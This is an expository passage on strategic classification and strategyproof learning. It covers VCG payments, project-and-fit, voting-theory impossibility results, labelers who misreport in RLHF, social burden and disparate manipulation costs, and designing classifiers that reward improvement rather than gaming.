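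One remedy is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme. The principal still picks the model with the lowest total loss, but each agent pays an amount equal to the loss that everyone else reports. In the example, if the first agent is honest, it has two errors and pays 1, because the other agent has one error. If it lies, it has one error and pays 2, so its total is still 3 and it gains nothing. In general, an agent's own loss plus its payment equals the loss of the whole group, which the principal is already minimising if the agent is honest. The principal can return some of the money, as long as each agent's refund doesn't depend on its own report.

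VCG payments work for any loss function, including squared loss, and sacrifice no accuracy. But they don't stop agents from colluding to misreport. Suppose three agents have the values 0, 1 and 2, the principal uses absolute loss and nobody gets money back. The model outputs 1, and the agents at 0 and 2 each pay 1 for the other's loss. If both report 1, the model still outputs 1 and neither pays anything. Payments are also awkward to collect from internet users, and sometimes law or ethics rules them out.

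Without payments, the principal has to give up some accuracy. Dekel and colleagues propose a method called project-and-fit:

1. Find the function that fits each agent's labels best.
2. Replace the agent's labels with the outputs of that function.
3. Fit one model to all the replaced labels.

In the example, the first agent's labels become 1, 1 and 1 before the final fit, so the principal has already made the change the agent would have made by lying. The method is group strategyproof under absolute loss when the model is a constant function or a line through the origin with one input variable. Its total loss is at most three times the lowest possible.

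The factor of 3 comes from taking a median of medians. At least half of the replaced labels are at or below the final constant. Each of those is an agent's median, so at least half of that agent's original labels are also at or below the constant. So at least a quarter of all original labels are at or below the constant, and by the same argument at least a quarter are at or above it. If the ideal constant is a distance *D* away, moving there would bring at most three quarters of the labels closer, by at most *D* each, and put at least a quarter farther away by the full *D*.

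No strategyproof method without payments can guarantee a factor better than 3 for these functions, even with two agents. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from requiring strategyproofness rather than from a poorly designed method.

### Why richer models run into dictators

Once the model can be any straight line, project-and-fit no longer prevents agents from gaining by misreporting. Suppose one agent has the points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (2, 0), written as (input, label). The method fits the line *y* = *x*/4, which misses the second agent's labels by an average of 5/8. If that agent reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the method fits the flat line *y* = 1, which misses the agent's true labels by an average of 1/2.

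A more general obstacle comes from voting theory. Choosing a model is like an election in which the candidates are functions and each agent ranks them by how well they fit its labels. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if voters can rank the candidates in any order, every strategyproof deterministic rule that can elect at least three different candidates is a dictatorship, which always elects the same voter's favourite.

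The theorem assumes that agents can rank the options in any order, so it doesn't apply directly to regression, where someone who likes a particular line will also like lines close to it. When the model is a constant, this kind of structure keeps agents from gaining by misreporting if the median is used. But when the model has two or more coefficients, an agent's preferred value for one can depend on the value of another, and related results in voting theory then again leave dictatorship as the only rule that prevents manipulation. Dekel and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the same is true of linear functions through the origin with at least two input variables when agents have three or more points each.

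A dictatorship can be extremely inaccurate. Suppose one agent has two points near *x* = 0, both labeled 0, and another has two points near *x* = 1, both labeled 1. The line *y* = *x* fits all four points almost perfectly. If either agent were the dictator, it would choose the flat line through its own two points, which is off by 1 on each of the other agent's points. As the points move closer to *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the ratio of the flat line's loss to the loss of *y* = *x* grows without limit.

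### Yes-or-no labels

In classification, an agent can't exaggerate a single label, but it can still flip some of its labels so that the chosen classifier gets others right. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) begins with a choice between two classifiers, one that labels everything positive and one that labels everything negative. In its example, a committee of teaching assistants decides whether to strike, and each member reports how many people in their department support it. If 60% of the economists oppose the strike, their representative does best by reporting that all of them do.

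The natural fix is to count each department as unanimous for its majority view, which is project-and-fit again. It makes at most three times as many errors as the better of the two classifiers, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller multiple. A short argument for this limit uses two agents with 101 labels each.

| Case | First agent | Second agent | Errors if yes | Errors if no |
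|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 yes | 50 yes, 51 no | 51 | 151 |
| 2 | 101 yes | 101 no | 101 | 101 |
| 3 | 51 yes, 50 no | 101 no | 151 | 51 |

The second agent prefers no in both cases 1 and 2, and can misreport its labels to make either case look like the other. If the rule gave different answers in these cases, that agent would lie in the one where the answer was yes. The first agent is in the same position in cases 2 and 3. A strategyproof rule must therefore give the same answer in all three cases. In either case 1 or case 3, that answer is wrong on 151 labels, while the other answer would be wrong on 51. With more labels per agent, the ratio of these two error counts approaches 3.

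Randomness reduces the guarantee to 2, the best possible. The principal totals the labels held by agents who lean towards yes and by those who lean towards no, then picks each answer with a probability proportional to the square of its total. A split of 60 to 40 gives the larger side a 69% chance. Using the totals instead of their squares would also be strategyproof, but its worst case is close to 3 when there are many agents.

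For some sets of more than two classifiers, every deterministic strategyproof rule can make more errors than the best classifier by a factor that grows with the size of the dataset. Meir and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all agents label the same inputs. Managers training a company spam filter, for example, might all label the last 1,000 emails sent to everyone. The head of research might mark every message from the sales department as spam, while the head of sales does the opposite.

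Even then, the worst case for deterministic rules gets worse as the number of managers grows. But if the principal picks one of the *n* managers at random and uses the classifier that best fits that manager's labels, it makes on average at most 3 − 2/*n* times the minimum number of errors. No manager has a reason to lie, because their labels matter only if they are picked.

We can bound this crude method's error by comparing each manager's favourite classifier with the best overall one. Suppose the best overall classifier disagrees with manager *i* on a share *d*ᵢ of the emails. Manager *i*'s favourite disagrees with *i* on at most *d*ᵢ, so the two classifiers differ on at most 2*d*ᵢ of the emails. The favourite therefore disagrees with another manager *j* on at most 2*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ. Averaging over all pairs gives a bound of three times the minimum error, less a small reduction for the cases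 where *i* and *j* are the same person. For some sets of classifiers, no strategyproof rule can guarantee anything better.

These guarantees concern errors on the emails the managers labelled. If those emails are only a sample of those the filter will classify, exact strategyproofness is impossible, even with a single agent. A manager who considers most company email spam might by bad luck receive a sample with no spam in it. The manager would then have to mislabel some of those emails to get a useful filter, and the lie would help the principal too.

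Larger samples make such accidents rare. For the choice between two classifiers, Meir and colleagues show that the expected error is at most twice the minimum plus ε if each of *n* agents labels more than (50/ε²) ln(10*n*/ε) points and is honest whenever lying can't help. For ten agents and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is about 34,500 labels each, a cautious upper bound on what a real principal would need. Dekel and colleagues similarly show that in regression, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as the sample grows.

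### Fitting lines and planes

Results for linear models are much better when each agent has only one data point. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, assume that the inputs are public and that each agent privately knows one output and wants the fitted value to be close to it. They show that minimizing absolute loss stays group strategyproof if the principal gives some agents more weight or adds a convex penalty for complicated models, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise.

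They also study a way to fit a line without minimising a loss. The principal divides the points into a left group and a right group and draws the line through the median point of each. Statisticians have long used such "resistant lines" because a few extreme values barely affect the fit.

Lying doesn't help because two different lines cross at most once. Since the groups don't overlap horizontally, the new line must be entirely above or entirely below the old one in at least one group. Suppose a lie raises the line throughout the left group. At least half of the group's points were on or below the old line, so those points are all strictly below the new one. For the new line to pass through the group's median, at least one of those agents must have reported a value higher than their true one. The line has moved away from that agent's true value, so the agent is worse off.

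With *d* input variables, the principal needs *d* + 1 groups, far enough apart that a flat surface can separate any of them from any others. Chen and colleagues turned to the ham sandwich theorem to prove that exactly one fitted plane then exists. In its best-known form, the theorem states that one straight cut can always halve two slices of bread and the ham between them.

It is hard to tell by intuition which methods are strategyproof. In 2004 Perote and Perote-Peña proposed a broader family of methods based on the median angle between points, and gave a long proof that these methods were strategyproof. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and constructed a counterexample with six points. In it, an agent whose true value is 3 gets a fitted value of 1 by reporting that value and 1.8 by reporting 1.8.

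Ordinary least squares can still be manipulated. Chen and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method has, in the worst case, at least twice the squared error of least squares, so any method whose error is always close to that of least squares can be manipulated too. Their positive results don't settle the conjecture about dictatorship, because it concerns agents with several points.

### People who train language models

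Developers of language models depend heavily on people's reported opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give responses that people would choose. A labeler with strong political views, for instance, could misreport which responses they prefer to shift the model towards those views.

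Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat misreporting as a game between *k* labelers. Each labeler values a response by a weighted sum of its features and wants the final model to give responses they value highly. The developer wants to maximise the average value over all labelers.

Their simplest example has two labelers and two features, here called detail and caution. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, while response B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about caution. If both report honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has 3/4, so the developer trains the model to give A. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the reported total for A falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4. The developer then trains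 the model to give B, which has no value to the second labeler. This misreport works against a published method that estimates each labeler's weights and maximises the sum. In the worst case, a single labeler can make that method's result almost worthless by claiming to care intensely about a feature nobody cares about.

The main theorem shows how much ruling this out can reduce performance. For any strategyproof RLHF method, there are cases in which it achieves at most 1/*k* of the optimal average value, and more data does not help.

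The proof treats RLHF as an election by giving each response its own feature, so that labelers can rank the responses in any order. Each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random rules, a strategyproof method must follow a fixed labeler, choose between two fixed responses or pick at random among such rules. Suppose ten labelers have ten different favourites but share a second choice. The shared choice averages almost 1, whereas any one labeler's favourite averages about 0.1. Rules limited to two fixed responses don't help, because with enough responses available, the shared choice can always be one they hardly ever pick.

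This worst case requires labelers who can hold any ranking at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates every labeler's weights, takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under pessimistic estimates of those medians. The most a labeler can gain by lying then shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. The independence assumption is strong, and it fails in the example with detail and caution, where the model can gain detail only by giving up caution.

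Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that their method approaches the best possible average as labelers and comparisons increase. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which happens if opinions are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.2, and 40% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.28, so the developer should want more of the feature. But the median stays at −0.2 however many labelers there are, so the method would suppress the feature.

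Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. They assume the trained model faces the same mix of two-way choices as the labelers did. Its expected effect on each person is then the same as if the developer picked a labeler at random for each choice and followed that labeler's answer. If honest labelers always pick the response they prefer, this amounts to a separate vote on each choice, in which lying can only make a labeler's preferred response less likely to win. Real labelers are inconsistent, so the result holds only approximately for them.

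The two papers study different methods, so they don't contradict each other. The method that fails in the two-labeler example estimates how strongly each person feels, so labelers can gain by exaggerating. Pooled votes from perfectly consistent labelers record only which response each person prefers.

Whether a lie is safe also depends on how the developer uses the votes. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), RLHF can implicitly aggregate preferences by Borda count, which gives a response one point for each rival that a labeler ranks below it. Suppose three labelers rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, B wins by 7 points to 6. The lie is safe because the developer keeps only the top response, so the false votes for C over A don't lead to C being used. In the setting of Wojtowicz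 and colleagues, the model would also have to choose between A and C, and the lie would make it give C more often, which the liars don't want.

Following random labelers can also lead to poor outcomes. If a few people care intensely and most people mildly prefer the opposite, the majority usually prevails, and the average value can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this problem in data on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In all four datasets, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the achievable value. This is decent evidence that the worst case is unusual, though it can't show whether people would lie under other rules.

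Developers who pay their labelers can also use the payments to encourage honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes VCG-style payments for fine-tuning alongside peer prediction, an older family of payment schemes that can reward honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that collects feedback from the same workers repeatedly, and aims to give honest workers more influence or pay over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that an earlier scheme of this kind assumed labelers want to influence the estimate of what people value, when they are more likely to care about what the final model does.

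All of these methods assume that labelers have a true preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have none and make up an answer on the spot, particularly on questions about values. In the study, removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

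## Where the interests of agents and principal part

The difference between the two sides' interests is easiest to see when applicants alter their own features, because each applicant cares about only one decision. The table shows both sides' payoffs in the three-step game before subtracting any manipulation cost, with a correct decision worth 1 to the principal.

| Applicant | Decision | Principal's payoff | Applicant's payoff |
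|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Accept | 1 | +1 |
| Qualified | Reject | 0 | −1 |
| Unqualified | Accept | 0 | +1 |
| Unqualified | Reject | 1 | −1 |

The two sides want opposite decisions only about unqualified applicants, so the game isn't zero-sum. A second difference, not shown in the table, is that only the applicant bears the manipulation cost. Even when both sides want the same decision, the principal therefore has no reason to keep that cost low.

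Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 in the running example left average spending at 0.2 per applicant, because a fifth of applicants still raised their scores by an average of one point. But it shifted that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

No applicant gains from the higher cut-off. Someone at 4 used to spend 1 to gain acceptance, which is worth 2, and now stays out. Someone at 6 used to get in without spending anything and now spends 1. People who only just qualify lose the most. An applicant at 5 also used to get in without spending anything, but would now have to spend 2, the full value of acceptance. Applicants lose an average of 0.4 each, and unqualified and qualified people each bear half of the total loss.

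### The burden on qualified applicants

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave the qualified applicants' share of this loss a name. The social burden of a classifier *f* is the expected cost that qualified agents must pay in order to be accepted:

*B*(*f*) = E[ min over accepted *y* of *c*(*x*, *y*) | the agent is qualified ]

In the running example, the social burden is zero at a cut-off of 5. At a cut-off of 7, the 40% of qualified applicants who start below it need to spend 1 on average to reach it, so the burden is 0.4.

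The definition includes costs that nobody would incur. For example, a cut-off of 9 has a burden of 1.6, even though everyone who starts below 7 would give up. Milli and colleagues prefer this definition to a measure based on what agents do, because they doubt that real people respond optimally. Their main result also holds when the measure is the average payoff of qualified agents.

That result takes as its baseline the rule that would be best if nobody gamed. Any rule that is more accurate than this one after gaming also has a higher social burden. The theorem assumes that the cost of changing features depends only on how likely someone with the old or new features is to be qualified. Moving to features with a higher likelihood costs more the larger the increase, and moving to features with a lower likelihood is free.

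1. As with separable costs, only the cheapest accepted features matter, so every classifier works like a cut-off, here on the likelihood.
2. Without gaming, the best cut-off is 0.5. With gaming, that cut-off also lets in people below 0.5, and lowering it would let in more of them. The principal can become more accurate only by raising it.
3. A higher cut-off costs more to reach for every qualified person who starts below it, and is cheaper for nobody.

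The running example fits these assumptions if the chance of being qualified rises gradually with the score instead of jumping from 0 to 1 when the score reaches 5. Many real cases don't fit. For example, a student can raise a test score with coaching but can't change last year's grades. The theorem doesn't cover a principal who becomes more accurate by switching from a feature that is easy to fake to one that nobody can change.

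Where it does apply, the principal can choose any point between the two extremes. In the running example, a cut-off of 6 gives half the accuracy gain with a quarter of the burden, for an error rate of 10% and a burden of 0.1. Milli and colleagues argue for intermediate cut-offs in cases such as disaster relief, where qualified people are in need and may find it very hard to change their features, but where gaming also diverts scarce aid. They also suggest raising a cut-off gradually if people need time to learn how to game it. Self-published romance authors, for example, swapped tips in private chat groups for gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

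A principal that cannot commit to a cut-off may end up at an intermediate one anyway. In the running example, every cut-off from 6 to 7 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side wants to change its move given what the other is doing. At 6, everyone who started between 4 and 6 shows a score of exactly 6, and half of them are qualified, so the principal can do no better by rejecting them. Below 6, most of the people at the cut-off are unqualified, so the principal would rather reject them. In general, the equilibria form an interval whose top end is the most accurate cut-off, so none of them imposes a higher burden than that one. But a principal that can commit and cares only about accuracy still has no reason to choose anything except 7.

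Averages can also hide differences between people who are nearly alike. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that a fixed cut-off can lead to very different costs for people with almost identical features. With a cut-off of 7, an applicant at 5.01 incurs a cost of 1.99 and one at 4.99 incurs none. Zuo and Khalili propose drawing the cut-off at random from a spread-out distribution, which makes expected costs change smoothly with the score. In the running example, a draw between 6.5 and 7.5 would raise the average error rate from zero to 2.5%. It isn't obvious that reducing the unfairness justifies these extra errors, because the applicant at 5.01 gets a place worth 2 at a cost of 1.99, so the two applicants' payoffs differ by only 0.01.

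### Two groups with different costs

So far, each point has cost every applicant the same. Suppose that for a second group of applicants, equal in size and with the same spread of scores, each point costs 2, perhaps because they must give up paid work to study. They can add at most 1 point, so the right cut-off is 6 for them and still 7 for the low-cost group.

| Cut-off | Error, low-cost group | Error, high-cost group | Average error | Burden, low-cost group | Burden, high-cost group |
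|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

No single cut-off is right for both groups. Every cut-off from 6 to 7 gives the lowest average error, 5%, but the mistakes differ. At 6, the principal accepts unqualified low-cost applicants who start between 4 and 5. At 7, it rejects qualified high-cost applicants who start between 5 and 6.

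*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that any cut-off worth considering leads to only two kinds of mistake, accepting unqualified people from the low-cost group and rejecting qualified people from the high-cost group. The result assumes that every change costs the high-cost group at least as much as the low-cost group, and that the high-cost group needs no higher score to be qualified. It also holds with several features if costs are linear.

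The principal may prefer the low-cost group's cut-off or the high-cost group's, depending on how the cost of gaining points rises. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size with evenly spread scores, where one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. They find that if each further point costs more than the last, the most accurate cut-off suits the low-cost group, and all the errors fall on qualified people in the high-cost group. Exam marks may well be like this, since the last few are usually the hardest to gain. If each further point costs less than the last, the most accurate cut-off suits the high-cost group.

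Separate cut-offs of 7 and 6 would eliminate the errors, but the principal would need to know each applicant's group. Hu and colleagues also point out that principals can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially when a legally protected characteristic defines the groups.

Equal costs would not guarantee equal burdens, because groups can also start with different features. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, and records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The researchers assumed a constant cost per point and calculated the difference between the groups' burdens at each cut-off. The difference grew as the cut-off rose, and grew faster if points cost black borrowers more.

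The scores in this case study are real, but the costs are invented, and the data don't show anyone altering a score. If every point costs the same to gain, the difference in burden must grow as the cut-off rises whenever one group's qualified members have lower scores throughout the range. So the data establish only the difference in scores, not how much money or effort the burden involves. The growth also depends on the measure used. If one compares the groups' average payoffs instead, a gap remains but needn't keep widening, because people who have given up on reaching the cut-off lose nothing more when it rises.

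An obvious remedy is to subsidize the high-cost group. If the principal in the running example pays half of that group's costs, both groups pay 1 per point, and a cut-off of 7 makes no errors.

Whether applicants benefit depends on which cut-off the principal would have used without the subsidy. If it was already 7, the subsidy lets in qualified high-cost applicants who start between 5 and 6 and halves the cost for those between 6 and 7, without hurting anyone. If it was 6, the cut-off rises to 7 and nobody gains. A high-cost applicant at 5.5 used to pay 1 to reach 6 and now pays 1.5 to reach 7, even with the subsidy. Low-cost applicants between 4 and 5 lose their places, and those between 5 and 7 pay more than before. Cut-offs of 6 and 7 were equally accurate before the subsidy, so the principal had no reason of its own to prefer 7, the cut-off at which the subsidy helps applicants.

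Hu and colleagues found the same effect in an example where the principal chooses the subsidy and the cut-off together, weighing classification errors against the cost of the subsidy. Scores run from 0 to 1, and members of the high-cost group qualify at 0.3. Without a subsidy, the principal's best cut-off is about 0.398, which classifies that group perfectly. With a subsidy, the principal pays about 44% of the group's costs and raises the cut-off to about 0.546. Qualified members of the group who start between 0.3 and 0.348 then miss out, and those who still have to raise their scores to get in pay more than before. The low-cost group is also worse off, so only the principal gains.

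Subsidies don't always backfire. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious principal can keep them from backfiring by using the same classifier as before, though this may reduce accuracy. If the principal in the running example pays half the high-cost group's costs but keeps the cut-off at 6, unqualified people between 4 and 5 in both groups get in, and the average error doubles to 10%.

For some cost functions, the principal and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their features. In the running example, the principal could then lower the cut-off from 7 back to 5 and make no errors, and qualified applicants in both groups would avoid the cost of changing their features.

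### Why unequal ability destroys information

When raising a score cost everyone 1 per point and the cut-off was 7, only qualified people raised their scores, so gaming didn't hide who was qualified. With two groups and a cut-off of 6.5, the people who score 6.5 include low-cost applicants who started as low as 4.5 and high-cost applicants who started no lower than 5.5. A principal who sees only the score can't tell them apart, and more training data would not help.

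Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this loss for graded decisions, such as an interest rate or a position in search results. Each agent has a natural action η, which is what the principal would see if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability γ. For a website, η might be its real relevance to a query and γ its owner's skill at search engine optimisation. The principal sees the agent's actual data *x* and sets the decision at *y* = β*x* + β₀, where β is the weight on the data. It wants *y* to be as close as possible to η, measured by squared error. The agent wants a high *y* and shows

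*x* = η + *m*βγ

where *m* measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general.

If every agent has the same γ, gaming adds the same amount to everyone's data, and the principal can subtract it. If γ varies, a high *x* might reflect a high η or a high γ. The more weight the principal puts on *x*, the more agents game and the less the principal can learn about η from *x*.

A principal who trains on data collected before anyone had a reason to game would choose β = 1. After agents respond, the principal could retrain on the new data and repeat this until the rule stops changing. At this fixed point, the rule is the best one for the data that agents produce under it. Frankel and Kartik prove that a principal who can commit to a rule should put less weight on the data than at any fixed point with a positive weight.

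In the paper's numerical example, η and γ are uncorrelated, both have variance 1, and *m* is 1. The paper's formulas then give the following losses, with the best β₀ for each weight.

| Rule | Weight β | Loss from uninformative data | Loss from using the data badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained before gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
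| Best with commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The rule trained before gaming does no better than ignoring the data. Retraining removes most of the loss, and commitment reduces the remaining loss by about 9%. At the fixed point, the principal is already using the data as well as possible given the current gaming, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. The lower weight also reduces gaming, and for a small change this benefit outweighs the harm.

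The best rule requires self-restraint from the principal, who could predict better with a weight of 0.74 once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59. If agents expected that switch, they would game more. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and suggest that a government might improve on it.

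Lowering the weight and raising the cut-off deal with different effects of gaming. A higher cut-off corrects for a shift that all agents share, while a lower weight reduces the differences between them. A lower weight also eases the conflict over costs, because an agent's spending on gaming in this model is proportional to β². Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts that spending by a quarter and makes decisions more accurate. So although accuracy and the agents' costs rise together in the theorem on social burden, they don't always do so.

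The best weight depends on how manipulable the data are, and approaches zero as *m* or the spread of gaming ability grows. If ability is unrelated to η, though, the best weight is never more than about 21% below the fixed point. But ability and η may well be related. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell poorly made products, whereas pupils with good test preparation often have good schooling too. If the most skilled gamers have the lowest η, commitment can be worth far more than in the example above.

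The argument also assumes that the principal wants to know η and has little interest in γ. But a college may value the ability to study hard for a test, since that ability could help in later courses. If the principal cares enough about gaming ability, the advice can reverse, and it may be better to put more weight on the data. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, so their result doesn't directly cover yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off.

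### When agents want the right answer

In all these models, agents want a high score or a place, whether or not they deserve it. But many predictions serve the people they concern, as Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) point out in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, citing search engines and recommendation systems. Someone who asks a website to recommend a coat, for example, wants the prediction to be correct. These users may still alter their features, but they do so to help the classifier get their case right.

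In Levanon and Rosenfeld's simplest model, each user has a private guess about their own true label and, if moving is easy enough, moves to where the classifier will agree with that guess. Suppose a classifier rejects everyone below a line, including a few qualified people just under it. If everyone below the line knows whether they are qualified, only the qualified will cross. Their movement gives the principal information that was missing from the original features. Users' guesses can be wrong, but on synthetic data Levanon and Rosenfeld found that movement improved accuracy for a wide range of error rates. When the guesses were very reliable, they were better than the classifier's predictions, so users had little need of the classifier.

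Incentives are formally aligned if some classifier is at least as accurate after agents respond as the best classifier would be if nobody moved. This definition concerns only whether movement has to harm the principal, so it can hold even when agents and the principal want different things. The running example with one group meets it, because a cut-off of 7 makes no errors after gaming, just as a cut-off of 5 makes none without it. Yet unqualified applicants in that example still want the wrong decision, and the principal's accuracy depends on qualified ones making the effort to move.

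Helpful movement can still cause problems for ordinary training methods. Many of these choose a boundary with a wide margin between it and the nearest data points, because such boundaries tend to work well on new cases. But users who cross a boundary change their features as little as possible and stop on it, so the margin after they move is zero and many different boundaries look equally good. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure how far a user's original features are from the nearest point at which the final decision would change.

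They tested this approach on data from 290 people who had each rated 40 coats. Simulated users adjusted their profiles so that the classifier would correctly predict their opinions of a few coats they already knew. When users knew 12 coats, training with the new measure improved accuracy by up to 5.7% over ordinary training, and with 24 coats the gain reached 6.4%. The gains were largest when users adjusted their profiles by the same mathematical criterion that the system used in training, which gives the designer of such a system a reason to disclose how it learns. The ratings were real, but the users' responses came from a formula that assumes they know the classifier and can solve a fairly difficult optimisation problem. The simulated system was also designed only to be accurate, whereas a real shop may prefer to recommend the coats that earn it the most.

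### A shared aim that still rewards lying

Even a principal who wants exactly what the agent wants can give the agent a reason to lie. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) consider a system that acts on a person's behalf, such as by choosing a dose of medicine. The system and the person both want the action to be as close as possible to the person's ideal. The system learns from other people's data, and the person then reports their own features at no cost.

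The trouble comes from regularisation, a penalty for complicated models. Here each feature the system uses adds to the penalty, so the system leaves out features that don't improve the fit enough. It is more likely to keep a feature when noise has exaggerated that feature's effect.

Suppose the ideal dose is 10 for non-smokers and 11 for smokers, but the system doesn't know this. It has one past record for each group, and each record is 1 too low with probability 3/4 or 3 too high with probability 1/4, so the errors average zero. The penalty is such that the system takes smoking into account only if the records differ by at least 4. There are three possible differences:

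- If both records have the same error, smokers appear to need 1 more than non-smokers, and the system ignores smoking.
- If only the non-smoker's record is too high, the records are 13 and 10, and the system again ignores smoking.
- If only the smoker's record is too high, the records are 9 and 14, and the system uses smoking.

A smoker's answer matters only in the last case, because in the other two the system gives everyone the same dose. In the last case, an honest smoker gets a dose of 14, which is 3 too high, while one who claims not to smoke gets 9, which is 2 too low. A smoker who understands the procedure is therefore better off lying, even though the system is designed only to give them the right dose.

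The effect's name recalls the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In this simple setting, honesty is optimal if there is no noise, if there is no penalty, or if errors are equally likely in both directions. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that the problem can persist in large samples if the penalty per observation stays the same. With the numbers above, a smoker would still do better by lying whenever the system used smoking. But as the sample grows, the measured difference approaches the true difference of 1, so the system almost never uses smoking and the lie almost never matters. In practice, analysts also reduce the penalty as they collect more data, and Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether the reduction is fast enough.

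With several features, people can gain by lying even without any noise. A later paper, *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022), shows that the small errors from leaving out many minor features can add up. Suppose a music service estimates how many hip-hop songs to put in a playlist. The right number is 10, plus 2 for listeners who have visited one major website and 1 for each of five minor websites they have visited. The penalty makes the service ignore the minor websites. If half of past listeners visited each of them, it adds their average contribution, 2.5 songs, to everyone's playlist. A listener who has visited only the major website wants 12 songs and gets 14.5, but would get 12.5 by deleting the cookie that records the visit.

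To benefit from deleting cookies, this listener needs to know that the minor websites would have raised the estimate. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that people have no reason to lie if they consider each feature independently and think it equally likely to raise or lower the right answer by any given amount. If people instead expect every website to move the answer in the same direction, deleting cookies can benefit only those who have relatively few.

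Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge that few patients or listeners could work this out for themselves, and suggest that firms might sell them advice, as firms already do for search rankings. A listener could also delete a cookie and see whether the recommendations improve.

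## Getting agents to improve instead of gaming

A listener who deletes a cookie still likes the same music, and an applicant in the running example who adds points is no more qualified than before. Often, though, people improve rather than game the classifier. A pupil who studies for an entrance test, for example, learns some of the material.

Suppose gaining points in the running example reflects real improvement, so that anyone who reaches 5 becomes qualified. With a cut-off of 5, applicants who start between 3 and 5 still climb to 5, but they are now qualified when they get there. The error rate falls from 20% to zero, and 70% of applicants end up qualified instead of 50%. The strategy-robust cut-off of 7 also makes no errors, but it gives applicants below 5 no reason to improve. A principal who treats all effort as gaming turns away the 20% of applicants who would have made themselves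 qualified under the lower cut-off.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a classifier *f* brings about as

*I*(*f*) = E[true label after agents respond to *f*] − E[true label beforehand]

They say that *f* incentivises improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. If a qualified applicant counts as 1 and an unqualified one as 0, a cut-off of 5 gives an *I*(*f*) of 0.2 when the points are real and 0 when they are fake. The measure is an average, so a rule can count as incentivising improvement even if many agents game it.

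To improve, agents must change causal features, those that affect the true label. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule raises applicants' skill. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants who start contributing get a better CV without becoming better programmers.

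### Making study pay

A teacher may want students to learn but see only their marks. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam mark and 1 to the homework mark, while an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark and teaches nothing. If the exam has weight *E* in the final grade and homework has weight *H*, an hour of study raises the grade by 2*E* + *H* and an hour of copying raises it by 3*H*, so students study only if *E* is greater than *H*. If the exam counts for 60% of the grade and homework for 40%, an hour of study adds 1.6 points to the grade and an hour of copying adds 1.2. If the weights are reversed, study adds 1.4 and copying adds 1.8, so students copy.

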